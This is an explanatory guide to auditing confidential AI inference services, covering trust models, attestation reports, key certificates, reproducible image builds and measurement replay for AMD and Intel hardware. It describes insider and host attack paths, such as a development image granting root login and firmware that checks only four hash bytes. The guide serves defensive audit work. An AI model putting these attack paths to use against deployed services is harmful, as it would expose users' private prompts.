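# Auditing confidential inference services: source code, measurement hashes, attestations and key certificates

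## What a confidential inference service claims, and the evidence behind it

A confidential inference service hosts an AI model in protected hardware that, the provider claims, prevents the operator from reading the prompts or the answers. (Inference means running a trained model on an input.) With an ordinary hosted model, the prompt travels encrypted to the provider's server, which decrypts it, and the user then relies on a privacy policy. A confidential service decrypts the prompt in a part of the processor that the machine's owner cannot look into. The processor signs a statement of the software it loaded there, which an outsider can compare with published source code. Smaller providers such as Phala, NEAR AI and Venice sell this as their distinguishing feature, and OpenAI announced in November 2026 that it is testing its own version (Miller, 2026, *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private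 Inference*).

Confidential inference services have to process the prompt in plain text, because methods for computing on encrypted data are still far too slow for large models. A computer the user doesn't control therefore holds a decryption key, whereas in end-to-end encrypted messaging only the correspondents' own devices hold the keys. The newsletter writer perfectforward concludes in *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* that such services bring real privacy benefits but not the guarantee that end-to-end encryption gives.

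### The parties and whom each must still trust

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by a security company and an AI developer, distinguishes three parties: the user who owns the prompt, the model owner who owns the weights (the numbers that training produced), and a service provider. The paper uses "service provider" for both companies that rent out machines and companies that sell inference. An audit has to treat these as separate parties and add the chip maker, which makes five. One company may fill several of these roles.

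The technology is mainly meant to protect customers from the cloud host, the company that owns the computers. *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation* (Powell, 2022), a talk on the chip maker AMD's design, lists what a hostile host could try: run a doctored hypervisor (the program that divides one computer among several virtual machines), attach devices that read memory directly, replay old memory contents, configure the platform insecurely, or start the customer's software from an altered image. The design relies on the host to keep the machine running, but not for secrecy or correctness. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) points out that the usual threat model excludes physical attacks and side channels (leaks through timing and similar by-products), so users still have to rely on a reputable host, even though the signed hardware statement contains nothing about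 who operates the machine.

The service provider assembles the software and sells access. The software it puts inside the protected area has access to the prompt in plain text, so the user must either trust the provider's code or find someone who has read it. The user faces the same choice when a model owner supplies the software along with the weights. According to NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the company's design does not protect against a malicious image from the model provider or an application that logs what users send.

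The model owner's own concern is theft of the weights, so it usually keeps them encrypted and runs a key server that releases the decryption key only to hardware that passes a test. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) notes that the key server then determines what counts as trusted. This arrangement can satisfy the model owner and still give the user nothing to check. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* therefore asks for two verifications, one by the model owner before it releases the weights and one by the user before sending the prompt.

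Everyone in the arrangement depends on the chip maker, which builds the isolation and whose keys back every signed statement. *Attestable Audits* (2025) says an untrusted cloud is acceptable only "as long as the vendor of the secure hardware is trusted". AI services usually require trust in two vendors, one for the main processor and one for the graphics processor (GPU).

The threat model assumes that an attacker may control everything outside the protected hardware, including the host's operating system, network and storage. Each party also treats the others as possible attackers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic quote the goal of the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, which is to make an attack by the machine's owner economically or logically unviable during execution. This is a weaker goal than making such an attack impossible, and more modest than most advertising.

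### From protected hardware to a signed report

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor's memory and execution that the machine's owner and operating system cannot read or alter. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *Common Terminology for Confidential Computing* (2022) lists three attributes of a TEE: nobody outside it can read its data, change its data, or change its code. The processor provides these protections by encrypting the TEE's memory and isolating it from other software, with debugging features switched off.

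Early TEEs such as Intel's SGX protected a single process, had little memory, and needed software written for them. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) dates AMD's move to the confidential virtual machine, or CVM, to 2020 with SEV-SNP, and Intel's to 2021 with TDX. A CVM is a whole virtual machine run as a TEE, and the processor encrypts its memory. Ordinary software runs in it with little or no change, which made it practical to put a model server inside. But the auditor has more to check, because the TEE now contains a complete operating system, and a flaw in any part of it can expose prompts.

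The model runs mostly on the GPU, a separate chip that the CPU's protection does not automatically cover. Recent NVIDIA GPUs have a confidential mode and their own signing key, fused into the chip at manufacture, as NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes. In the common design, the CVM decrypts the prompt, encrypts it again for the GPU and sends it there, so an auditor needs evidence from both the CPU and the GPU.

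A CVM starts from a CVM image: the firmware, kernel, file system and settings. As the machine loads, AMD's security processor (a small separate processor that the host does not control) folds each page of initial memory into a running hash. A hash function turns any input into a short value of fixed length, and in practice nobody can find a second input that gives the same value. With LD for the launch digest and ‖ for joining end to end, Powell gives the rule, slightly simplified, as:

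LD ← Hash(LD ‖ page ‖ page metadata)

Each step takes the previous step's result as input, so changing one byte or the order of two pages changes the final value, which is the measurement.

Intel's TDX also takes a launch measurement, and it adds registers for software that loads later. Code inside the CVM can extend a register with a new hash but cannot return it to an earlier value. The hardware's evidence does not cover anything left out of both the launch digest and the registers, and model weights are the usual example. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a generic image that fetches and decrypts whichever model the owner supplies. Two machines using such an image can have identical measurements while running different models.

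On request the processor issues an attestation report, which Intel calls a quote. AMD's version contains, among other fields:

- the measurement;
- the policy for this CVM, which includes whether the host may use debugging commands on it;
- version numbers of the processor's firmware and microcode, which let a reader see whether fixes for known flaws are in place;
- settings of the platform and an identifier for the chip;
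- report data, a 64-byte field that the CVM fills as it likes.

The chip signs all of this with a key derived from a secret unique to that chip. AMD certifies the key through a chain of certificates ending at AMD's root certificate, so anyone who has the root certificate can check the signature without asking the host or the provider.

The firmware does not interpret the report data, so the CVM's software can use the field to prove that a public key belongs to the attested CVM. This is called key binding. When the CVM starts, its software generates a key pair, keeps the private key in encrypted memory, and puts a hash of the public key into the report data. The report's signature covers that hash. If the host offers the client a different public key, its hash will not match, and the client can refuse to continue.

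Report data can also carry a nonce, a random value that the client has just sent, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. *RFC 9334*, which the internet standards body IETF published to describe how such checks fit together, explains that a matching nonce shows that the signing happened after the client chose the nonce, but not when the hardware took the measurement. A CVM that booted three weeks ago still signs reports with the hash from three weeks ago, which may not reflect later changes to the software inside it.

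### The privacy claim as a chain

With these parts in hand, the provider's claim breaks into four statements:

1. This source code gives this CVM image.
2. This image gives this hash.
3. Genuine hardware reports this hash now.
4. Only the machine that reports it holds this key.

If all four are true, and the source contains nothing that stores prompts or sends them elsewhere, then only code open to inspection can read a prompt encrypted to that key. If any one is false, the others provide little assurance. For example, a valid signature over a hash is of little use if nobody knows which program the hash represents. An expected measurement is the hash that an auditor computes, or a provider publishes, for the approved image. According to kvant's *Who verifies the verifier?* (2026), a cloud provider's documentation, without expected measurements every correctly signed report would be equally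 valid, including one from a modified kernel.

Publishing the expected measurement without the software behind it does not help much either. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) explains that a customer who receives only the hash of a proprietary program can confirm that a program with that hash is running, but cannot tell what the program is or whether it has a backdoor. The customer has to trust whoever supplied the hash.

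The word "only" in the fourth statement also needs care, because some services run many identical CVMs and some derive their keys from a separate key service. Phala's *Complete Chain of Trust* says that in Phala's design, disk, connection and signing keys all come from the key service's root keys, so a malicious key service would compromise everything. In such cases the statement has to read "only machines that pass the same test hold this key", and those machines include the key service.

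### The checklist

Each row of the table below lists evidence that an auditor should be able to obtain or produce. A key certificate is the signed evidence that ties a public key to an attested confidential virtual machine (CVM). Some providers build one by putting a hash of the attestation report into an ordinary web certificate, while others send the report and the key together.

| Item | Question it answers | Deception that becomes possible without it |
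|---|---|---|
| CVM image source | What does the code do with a prompt, and does this source really produce this image? | The provider publishes harmless source and runs an image with one addition that copies prompts to a log. |
| Expected measurement | Which hash should an honest machine report? | Any correctly signed report passes, whatever software it describes. |
| Fresh CPU report | Did a genuine processor start this image, with debugging off, and is that machine answering now? | A program imitates a TEE, a CVM in debug mode lets the host read its memory, or the host replays the report of a retired machine. |
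| GPU evidence and commitment to the model weights | Is the GPU genuine and in confidential mode, and which model is it running? | The prompt goes to a GPU whose memory the host can read, or the provider substitutes a cheaper or altered model under the same name. |
| Encryption key certificate | Does the key to which the client encrypts belong to the attested CVM? | The host shows an honest CVM's report next to its own key and decrypts every prompt. |
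| Signing key certificate | Did the attested CVM produce this answer? | An outside machine writes or changes the answer and signs it with a key that has no tie to the hardware. |
| The same evidence for every further machine that sees the prompt | Where else does the prompt exist in plain text? | A router, search tool or billing server outside any TEE keeps a copy, while the model server passes every test. |
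| Public history of versions | What ran on a given day, and did all users get the same thing? | The provider serves a leaking version to one customer for an afternoon and then restores the clean one. |

The two key certificates look alike but serve different purposes. The encryption key keeps a prompt secret on its way to the protected machine. The signing key lets a user show afterwards where an answer came from. In OpenGradient's *Private Inference*, for instance, the protected machine uses a key bound to the same attestation to sign the time, a hash of the request and a hash of the output. A service can bind either key without binding the other, so a good result for one is not evidence about the other.

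The line about further machines is easy to overlook because providers tend to talk about the machine that runs the model. In Anthropic's 2025 sketch, the prompt appears in plain text on both the inference server and an API server, which turns the prompt into tokens and runs most of the logic around the request. Tinfoil, a company that sells confidential inference, runs its router in a separate TEE because the router reads requests to choose a machine, run web searches and count usage. An auditor has to establish whether a gateway, meaning a machine between the client and the model server that handles routing, billing or access, receives the prompt in plain text.

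Providers also publish checklists. io.net's *Verification Guide* has six checks, on the nonce, the two hardware reports, the image hash, the signing key and the signature on the answer. It compares the image hash only with the company's latest official release, and does not cover source code, encryption keys or past versions. Phala's list has fifteen items, covers far more of the material above, and ends with a short proof that if every item passes, "no compromise is possible".

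That proof fails because it assumes that an attacker must modify some component, which would change a hash or break a signature. An attacker who exploits a bug in the approved software need not modify anything that the hardware measures. Every item still passes, correctly, since the machine did start the approved code. Miller describes an intrusion of this kind at NEAR AI in November 2026. This is why the first line of the table is about what the code does with a prompt, and why checking signatures cannot replace reading the code.

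### The check on each connection and the occasional audit

"Verification" can mean two different activities. The first is a routine that the user's software runs before it sends a prompt. The software fetches the attestation report, checks the signatures up to the chip maker's root, and compares the measurement with the expected value. It also checks the nonce, if the service supports one, and confirms that the encryption key matches the report. It should encrypt the prompt only if every step succeeds. Tinfoil's client software, for example, refuses the connection when the measurements differ.

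The other is an audit, which takes a person, or now an AI system directed by a person, hours or days. The auditor reads the source, rebuilds the image, works out the expected measurement independently, traces the prompt through every machine, and reviews the record of past versions. Miller describes the core of the method as a search for gaps where the host could change what runs, or what the running code can reach, without the change appearing in the attestation.

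Tinfoil's client takes the expected measurement from a published record because, Tinfoil says, rebuilding an image on every connection would be far too slow. A build service compiles the code, and the result goes into a transparency log, a public record where anyone can see new entries and nobody can remove one unnoticed. The log proves which file the build service produced, but not that the file matches the source. Tinfoil leaves that check to an auditor who rebuilds the image.

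The routine check is therefore only as reliable as the audit of the version it accepts, and that audit does not cover a version released the following week. Frequent releases make this a practical problem. By Miller's account, the company teemoon had to review dozens of images between July and November 2026 to keep up with NEAR AI alone. A user who hears that a service "has been audited" should ask which measurement the auditor arrived at and whether the client accepts only that measurement.

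RFC 9334 describes two ways to arrange the routine check. In the "background-check" model, the relying party sends the raw evidence to a verifier of its choice, which may be a program on its own machine. In the "passport" model, the service gets a verdict from an outside verifier and presents it to the relying party. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes a product that uses both. On AMD hardware, a program on the customer's side examines the CPU evidence itself, while on Intel hardware it accepts a short-lived token from an attestation service that Intel runs. The passport model adds a party that the user must trust, though if that party is the chip maker, the user already trusts it for the hardware.

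The test a service passes at start-up to receive the model's decryption key protects the model's weights, but it does not verify the user's connection. NVIDIA describes this exchange as typically a one-time event. A user whose own software never checks an attestation report is trusting the provider just as they would with an ordinary inference service, whatever hardware it runs on.

### What the checklist does not cover

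**Availability.** The host can switch the machine off, block the network or refuse to start the CVM, and attestation can't prevent this. An outage threatens privacy if the client software quietly falls back to an ordinary model when the confidential one doesn't respond, because the host can then easily get the prompts by causing an outage.

A commitment to the model weights shows that the service is running one particular file. It doesn't show that the model's answers are correct, and neither does a signature on those answers. Checking whether the model is accurate, or has unwelcome behaviour trained into it, requires other kinds of test.

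**The user's own device.** Tinfoil's documentation counts the client among the trusted parts of the system. Any other service must do the same, because the prompt and the answer both appear on the user's device in plain text. The service's hardware can't protect them from spyware on a laptop, a browser extension that reads the page, or exposure through a cloud backup of the chat history. The device also runs the program that checks the connection, and that program often comes from the same provider it is meant to check. If an update removed the comparison of hashes, the user probably wouldn't notice. An auditor can read the client's source code if the provider publishes it, as Tinfoil does, but only the device's owner can find out which version is installed.

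## Source code: reading it and rebuilding the image

An audit starts with the source code because all the later evidence refers back to it. The auditor reads the code for ways a prompt could leave the machine, and builds the CVM image from it to check whether it matches the one the provider runs.

### What to ask for

A provider that publishes only its model server has published a small part of what can read a prompt. The auditor needs:

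- the firmware that starts the virtual machine, usually a build of the open-source OVMF, with its build options;
- the kernel, its configuration and its command line;
- the initial ramdisk (a small temporary file system that the kernel runs first) and the recipe for the main file system;
- the start-up scripts and the service definitions that decide what runs and in what order;
- the code that requests attestation reports, holds the private keys and decrypts requests;
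- the model server and any proxy in front of it inside the CVM;
- the list of containers (applications packaged with their own files), with a hash for each, and the settings they receive.

An audit should cover build options because the same source can produce a safe or an unsafe program. zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack* (2025) reviewed dstack, Phala's open-source framework for running containers in CVMs, and found that dstack built its OVMF firmware in a configuration meant for a trusted host. Someone who read the firmware source but not the build file would have missed this. OVMF's documentation describes another configuration, in the same source tree, meant for a host that may be an attacker, and dstack's developers switched to it after the audit.

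An auditor checking that prompts stay confidential doesn't need the source code of systems that never receive them. For example, Tinfoil does not publish its billing and account systems, which run outside the TEE. The router inside the TEE sends them token counts, timestamps, the customer's API key and similar records, but the code that assembles those records is open, so an auditor can read it and confirm that no prompt text is sent with them.

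The best way to test whether the published set is complete is to start from the image and work backwards. The provider's own component list isn't enough, because a builder can publish an innocuous list and still put malware in the image (Red Hat, 2026). The auditor should mount the file system, list every executable, and trace each one to a publicly accessible package or repository. The auditor should then search the build recipe for downloads from private addresses, follow the boot process, and note every disk, settings file and container that the machine reads after it starts. A successful rebuild covers most of these checks at once, since a missing part either stops the build or changes the hash, but it can't reveal code that the machine downloads later.

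### The rebuild, step by step

1. Pin the inputs. The auditor checks out the exact version of the source that the provider names for the running release, and fixes the compiler, the packages and the base container. Names and version tags are not enough, because someone can move them to a different file. AWS, in its instructions for its own enclaves, tells developers to pin the base image by hash.
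2. Build in a clean environment, on a machine that the provider doesn't control. dstack's build script starts a fresh container and compiles the firmware, the kernel, the initial ramdisk and two versions of the main file system inside it. Leftovers from earlier builds can hide a missing input, so the auditor should clear them. The image builder mkosi has a command for this which, according to Arch Linux's *mkosi(1)*, can also delete the package cache.
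3. Compare hashes one component at a time. A single hash over everything shows only that something differs. Separate hashes for firmware, kernel, ramdisk and file system show where to look.
4. Explain each difference. The auditor unpacks both files and finds the bytes that differ. If the cause seems to be a build date, the way to confirm it is to set the build's clock to the provider's date and run it again. If the hashes then match, the explanation was right. A difference that nobody can explain goes into the audit as an open finding, however small it is.

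The time and disk space needed for a rebuild vary a lot. Flashbots, which runs CVMs for the Ethereum blockchain, reports in *Beyond Yocto* that rebuilding its older images takes several hours and hundreds of gigabytes of disk. A dstack developer replied under the post that dstack takes about 30 minutes to build from scratch, or 45 with GPU support. At that speed an outsider can rebuild every release and check it, provided the provider has done the work needed to make the comparison meaningful.

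### What makes two builds differ

Many build tools write the current time into their output. The usual remedy is to set the environment variable SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH, which gives them all one fixed date. File order, folder names and random identifiers also make builds differ. A recipe that installs the latest version of a package will produce a different image once a newer version is released. Proprietary toolchains are worse, because an outsider may not be able to run the build at all.

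Yocto, the build system that dstack uses, compiles the whole operating system from source. Flashbots got identical images on every machine when it ran Yocto in a minimal container. But Flashbots' configuration consisted of extensive changes to Yocto's reference system, so an auditor had to understand the reference system first.

mkosi assembles an image from packages that a Linux distribution such as Debian has already compiled. The recipe is short and easy to read, and the auditor now depends on Debian's build servers. Flashbots' *Building Trust Through Reproducibility* offers three depths of checking. A script can recompile every package in its original build environment, which takes hours. A quicker script looks up the results of Debian's own rebuilding service and finishes in seconds. Most users would just run mkosi and compare the final image. The quick script had a gap when Flashbots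 described it: the image used packages from a fixed date, whereas the script compared them with Debian's results for the latest versions.

Nix identifies each input by hash and normally builds without network access, which keeps unpinned packages from changing the build. A compiler can still write the date into a file, so a Nix build needs testing for reproducibility.

None of the three can rebuild a program that is available only as a binary. An image for NVIDIA GPUs usually contains driver libraries whose source NVIDIA doesn't publish. The recipe can pin those files by hash so that everyone builds the same image, but nobody outside NVIDIA has read their source. A reproducible image can therefore include components that aren't open to inspection, and an audit should list them.

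### Build provenance as a substitute

Many providers offer build provenance instead of a rebuild, or alongside one. A build service signs a statement that it made a certain file from a certain version of the source. Under SLSA, a widely used framework for such statements, the record includes the repository, the commit (the exact version), the build environment, the dependencies and the hash of the output. Practical CoCo's *Reproducibility*, a guide to confidential computing, places provenance on a scale:

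| Level | What the provider supplies | Whom the auditor trusts for the match between source and file |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque | A binary | Whoever built it |
| Source available | Source and build instructions | Whoever built it |
| Maintainer-signed | A maintainer's signature saying that the file matches the source | The holder of the signing key, or several holders who must sign together |
| Provenance-verified | A build service's signed record | The build service |
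| Reproducible | A build that gives anyone the same hash | No outside builder |

Provenance is quick to check and identifies the commit the auditor should read. However, an attacker who takes over the build service can make it sign a false record. Rebuilding the image from the recorded commit would reveal that the published image came from something else.

Flashbots concedes that users must trust their compiler. A backdoored compiler that everyone shares would give everyone the same bad file, so Practical CoCo's description of the top level as needing no trust in any builder is slightly too strong.

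The levels apply to each component separately. A service's application can be reproducible while its operating system has only provenance and nobody outside the cloud company has seen its firmware. An auditor who reports only the best of the three levels misdescribes the service.

### Reading for leak paths

Rebuilding the image from source can produce the expected measurement hash even if the program copies prompts to its owner, so someone also needs to read the code. Because the image includes a whole operating system, that person needs to know where to look first.

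- Remote login. Search the image for an SSH server (the usual program for logging in from another machine) and for login prompts on the virtual console. zkSecurity found leftover console login programs in dstack's production image. They did not run by default, and an attacker would have needed a further flaw to start them, but a successful attack would have given a root shell without changing the measurement.
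- Debug images. Projects often build a development image and a production image from one recipe. Establish which one is running, and compare the package lists.
- Logs. Follow what the program prints when a request succeeds and, separately, when it fails, because error messages often quote their input. At the time of zkSecurity's audit, dstack passed everything that containers printed to the host by default.
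- Outbound connections. List every address the code contacts and read the function that builds each message. Check the network devices too. NCC Group (2025), which reviewed WhatsApp's confidential AI service, found that the CVM set up unneeded network interfaces supplied by the host, through which private data could have left.
- Code fetched or built at start-up. A settings file that names a container by a tag such as "latest" keeps the same hash when someone replaces the container behind the tag. zkSecurity showed that a dstack machine would then run the new code and still produce a valid attestation report.
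- Settings that the operator can change. For every variable that the operator may fill in, trace what the program does with it. In WhatsApp's service an insider could have set one called LD_PRELOAD, which makes Linux load a library of the setter's choice into a program as it starts. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, fixed this before launch.
- Admin routes without a password. List every route that the servers answer, including those for health checks, reloading models and changing settings, and see which ones demand credentials. Host tools count as well: dstack's production image included the QEMU guest agent, which lets a host read files and run commands inside the machine. The host would have had to attach a device first. Doing so at launch changed the measurement, and the configuration blocked it afterwards, a barrier that zkSecurity called brittle. The developers removed the agent.

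Small settings can combine into a leak even where each looks harmless alone.

### RedPill's development image

RedPill sells access to many AI models through one interface, including models that Phala hosts in TEEs. In May 2026, *Is private inference real yet?*, a public registry that retests such services daily, recorded a three-part login path on the Phala machines.

The machines started from a dstack image whose name contained "dev". dstack's development image includes an SSH server, while its production image has none and disables logins. The settings file let the operator supply a variable named DSTACK_AUTHORIZED_KEYS. A script in the same file ran before the containers started and wrote the variable's contents into the list of keys that may log in as root, the account with full control. An operator who supplied a key could log in from the host and read whatever the model server had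 in memory.

The script was in the settings file, and the hardware's evidence covered that file's hash, so no measurement had to be forged or altered. According to zkSecurity, dstack measures the settings file, including the names of permitted variables, but not the values the operator supplies. The measurement would therefore be the same whether the operator had supplied a login key or left the field empty. *Is private inference real yet?* shows two of the Phala-hosted models passing the checks on the nonce, the Intel report, the key binding, the GPU evidence and the settings hash.

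Rebuilding the image wouldn't have revealed the problem either. The same dstack recipe produces both images, so the development image also has a valid expected hash. The warning signs were the image's name, the SSH server in its package list, and two lines in the settings file. An auditor could find all of these in an afternoon.

The registry concludes that no client-side check can close the gap. A client could refuse every development image, but the user would then have no service to connect to. Only the operator could fix the problem, by starting the production image, which required no change to the settings file. The operator had not done so when the registry recorded the finding.

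The finding concerns what the operator could do and includes no evidence that anyone logged in. The registry applies it to every model whose name begins with "phala/", but its own table shows that RedPill sent requests for some of those models to other hosts, so the finding is safest read as covering the machines that Phala ran. RedPill tells customers that they need not trust its operators or system administrators, but asks them to trust Phala for "model deployment integrity", a phrase few customers would take to include a root login. Bednar (2026), in *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, found a similar problem on Venice's gateway that August, with a development image and a possible root key.

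### Closed source and the auditor under a confidentiality agreement

Even a provider that publishes everything it wrote may depend on a cloud company's firmware. For Google Cloud, deeglaze's *gce-tcb-verifier* describes tools for signing reference measurements of Google's own version of the firmware. The signature proves that Google approved a file with that hash, but it doesn't let an outsider derive the file from source. Unless an auditor can rebuild the firmware, the audit should list it as something users have to trust Google for. Practical CoCo says that Microsoft publishes the source of the equivalent layer on Azure, but that nobody can reproduce the production builds. AWS publishes firmware that anyone can rebuild with Nix, although Practical CoCo says that AWS alters the customer's operating system image with a closed-source tool before launch.

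Meta paid the security company Trail of Bits to audit the closed source code of WhatsApp's Private Processing, which summarises users' messages in CVMs. Six consultants spent twelve engineer-weeks on the audit in February 2025, with full access to the source and the running machines. In *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing*, Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025) reported 28 issues. They rated one of them, TOB-WAPI-18, as high severity because outsiders could not reproduce the CVM image.

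The image mixed public packages with binaries that Meta had compiled itself. An engineer built the firmware by hand, and the deployment process then fetched it from internal storage. Hess and colleagues describe how an insider could exploit this by swapping in firmware that compares only the first 4 bytes of a 32-byte hash. The altered firmware would go into a legitimate release and behave normally in every test. The insider would then generate a malicious ramdisk whose hash matches those 4 bytes, which takes around four billion attempts and is feasible on an ordinary computer. Loading that ramdisk would give the insider root access. The altered firmware's hash would have been properly approved and would appear in Meta's public log.

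Hess and colleagues judged that in the setup they first saw, one engineer could have added malicious code that even Meta's security staff were highly unlikely to find. In any confidential audit, an auditor who has read every line of the source still cannot vouch for the image unless something ties the image to that source.

Meta then introduced automated builds that recorded provenance, and either put each binary under version control or listed its checksum. Hess and colleagues marked the finding as partially resolved. Meta's own staff could now check the images much better, but outside reviewers still could not get full assurance from source code alone. In April 2026, Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* still described full reproducibility as challenging.

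An auditor with this kind of access can vouch that it found no leak in a given commit and that building that commit produced a given hash. The public has to trust that the auditor was competent and that Meta showed the auditor the code it ships. The review excluded some parts, including AMD's and NVIDIA's firmware and drivers. Meta records hashes of the model weights and prompts in a public log, but only reviewers under a confidentiality agreement may see the contents.

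For images that Meta releases after the audit, Hess and colleagues recommended a fixed maximum delay between logging an image's hash and publishing the image. If Meta has to hold an image back for longer, they want an independent reviewer to examine the changes and publish the result. Users would then at least have an outside assessment of the version handling their messages.

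## Expected measurement hashes: computing the value and finding what it leaves out

An auditor who has rebuilt a CVM image can't compare it directly with an attestation report, because the processor hashes memory as the host loads it, along with some facts about the virtual machine, rather than the image file. The auditor therefore has to compute the measurement that an honest launch would produce. Doing so also shows what the measurement leaves out, and the host can change any of that without changing the measurement.

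### AMD's single launch measurement

On AMD's SEV-SNP everything goes into the launch digest, LD, a 48-byte value that starts at zero and takes in one 4-kilobyte page at a time. AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) gives a fuller rule than Powell's simplified one. Without two minor fields, it is:

LD_new = SHA-384(LD_old ‖ SHA-384(page contents) ‖ page type ‖ permissions ‖ address)

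The address is part of the hash, so the host can't load the right page in the wrong place unnoticed. For some pages, though, the rule puts zero where the hash of the contents would go, so the measurement shows that a page of that type was at that address but not what was in it. This applies to pages of the type AMD calls "unmeasured" and to two special pages: one where the security processor puts secrets for the CVM, and one where the hypervisor lists the processor's features. The security processor checks the list of features for insecure values, but only within two ranges of feature numbers.

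Auditors normally use a program for the calculation. VirTEE's *sev-snp-measure*, an open-source tool, adds up the value in three steps:

1. the OVMF firmware;
2. the kernel, the initial ramdisk and the kernel command line, if the host passes them in directly;
3. the starting state of every virtual processor.

The tool's documentation includes a sample run for one virtual processor, which gives a 96-digit value beginning 1c8bf2f3. The cloud company Verda publishes a script that runs the same tool and compares the result with the measurement in a live report.

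The third step can cause a mismatch even when the software is correct. The starting state contains an identifier for the processor type, so the same image gives different values on different types. It also contains feature flags, whose usual value changed from 0x1 to 0x21 after Linux kernel 6.6. If the calculated and reported values differ, the auditor should ask the provider for the flags and the number and type of virtual processors, then recalculate. The auditor should accept the provider's explanation only if the new result matches the reported value.

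The second step depends on how the host starts the machine. QEMU, a program that many hosts use to run virtual machines, can put a small table of hashes of the kernel, the ramdisk and the command line into measured memory. QEMU's *AMD Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV)* describes the table for two older versions of AMD's technology, and VirTEE's tool takes the same three inputs for SEV-SNP. The measurement covers the table, and the firmware has to compare the actual kernel with it. The doctored firmware in Hess and colleagues' scenario cut this comparison down to 4 bytes.

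If the host doesn't pass in a kernel this way, AMD's measurement may cover only the firmware. On Google's cloud, according to Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation*, the AMD report covers the hardware and firmware environment. Evidence about the boot loader and kernel comes from a Google-managed virtual TPM, which is a software imitation of a security chip. Unless a service on such a machine adds its own evidence, the audit should list the kernel among the things users trust Google for.

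### Intel's MRTD and four run-time registers

Intel's TDX splits the same material across five registers. MRTD holds the launch measurement, and RTMR0 to RTMR3 record what loads afterwards. Intel's design guide for TDX firmware (2023) assigns a purpose to each register, and Phala's *Attestation Fields* describes how dstack uses the four RTMRs.

| Register | Contents in Intel's design | What writes it | Contents in dstack |
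|---|---|---|---|
| MRTD | Code of the virtual firmware | Intel's TDX module, as the host loads the CVM | Virtual firmware |
| RTMR0 | Firmware settings, the host's description of the machine, hardware tables, Secure Boot settings | The firmware | Virtual hardware |
| RTMR1 | The boot loader, or the kernel if the firmware starts it directly | The firmware | Kernel |
| RTMR2 | The ramdisk and command line, and the kernel if a boot loader starts it | The boot loader or the operating system | Command line and ramdisk |
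| RTMR3 | Reserved for special uses | Software in the CVM | Application identity, container list, machine identifier, key service |

Only MRTD comes from Intel's own module. Software inside the CVM supplies the hashes for the other four registers, so malicious firmware could write the hash of a clean kernel into RTMR1 and then boot a different kernel. The auditor should therefore first check that MRTD matches firmware whose source someone has read. The auditor can then rely on that firmware's entries in RTMR0 and RTMR1, and in turn on the later measurements made by the kernel that RTMR1 identifies.

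zkSecurity placed dstack's ramdisk in RTMR1 with the kernel, while Phala's documentation places it in RTMR2. The two may describe different versions of dstack. An auditor can find out which register a running machine uses from its event log.

Phala's dstack-mr program calculates MRTD and the first three run-time registers. It needs the number of processors and the amount of memory as well as the image's metadata, because the host's description of the machine is measured into RTMR0. Each image therefore has a separate set of expected values for each machine size. Intel describes a cut-down firmware that doesn't take this description from the host, so every register can be predicted when the image is built.

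### Replaying an event log

Software adds an entry to a run-time register by the extend rule:

new register = SHA-384(old register ‖ SHA-384(event))

An event is a record such as "the container list has this hash". The register keeps only the latest result, so the CVM also writes the events to a log. The log is unsigned and the host could edit it, so the auditor checks it by replaying it. The auditor applies the rule to each entry in turn and compares the last result with the register value in the signed report.

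Phala's *Verify Your Application* has an example with three events in RTMR3: the hash of the application's configuration, an identifier for this particular CVM, and the identity of the key service. Let d₁, d₂ and d₃ be the SHA-384 hashes of the three events, H the same hash function, and R₀ a string of 48 zero bytes. Then:

R₁ = H(R₀ ‖ d₁)

R₂ = H(R₁ ‖ d₂)

R₃ = H(R₂ ‖ d₃)

R₃ should equal the RTMR3 value in the report.

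Suppose the operator starts the CVM with an altered configuration. The measured system software records the configuration's hash, d₁′, before any container runs, so the signed report contains H(H(H(R₀ ‖ d₁′) ‖ d₂) ‖ d₃). The operator can still edit the log to show the approved d₁, but replaying the edited log produces R₃. This differs from the signed value, which reveals the edit.

The order of events affects the result, just as the order of pages affects AMD's launch digest. If the first two events were swapped, the second result would be H(H(R₀ ‖ d₂) ‖ d₁) instead of R₂. A malicious container that starts later can add a fourth event, but it can't insert one before the first or remove the first. The auditor can therefore distinguish what the system recorded before the applications started from what the applications may have added.

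A provider can't publish one expected value for RTMR3 because the second event in the example differs on every CVM, which makes the final value differ too. The auditor has to replay the log and then compare the individual events that matter, such as the configuration hash, with the approved ones.

A replay can be done carelessly. Each log entry may contain both a readable text and the text's hash. If the auditor's program takes the hashes from the log as given, a forger can leave them alone and change only the text, and the replay will still succeed. The program has to recompute every hash from the event's name and content, as Phala does in its pseudocode:

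d = SHA-384(0x08000001 ‖ ":" ‖ event name ‖ ":" ‖ content)

The auditor should also replay every RTMR3 entry instead of expecting a fixed number of them. Phala's pages list three events in one place and ten in another, and zkSecurity's audit listed five. One of those five, "boot-mr-done", marks the end of a start-up phase. It's safest to accept a configuration hash only if it appears before this marker, since applications can ask dstack to record their own events.

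### One hash for a whole disk

A CVM's main file system can be several gigabytes, and the host doesn't load it into memory at launch. It can still come under the measurement through a Merkle tree, a way of combining many hashes into one. For a disk of four blocks, b₁ to b₄, the calculation is:

h₁ = H(b₁), h₂ = H(b₂), h₃ = H(b₃), h₄ = H(b₄)

h₁₂ = H(h₁ ‖ h₂), h₃₄ = H(h₃ ‖ h₄)

root = H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄)

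Changing one byte of b₃ changes h₃, then h₃₄, then the root. To check b₃ against the root, the kernel needs only that block, h₄ and h₁₂, so it can check each block when it reads it instead of going through the whole disk at start-up. Linux does this with dm-verity, which Tinfoil describes as intercepting every disk read.

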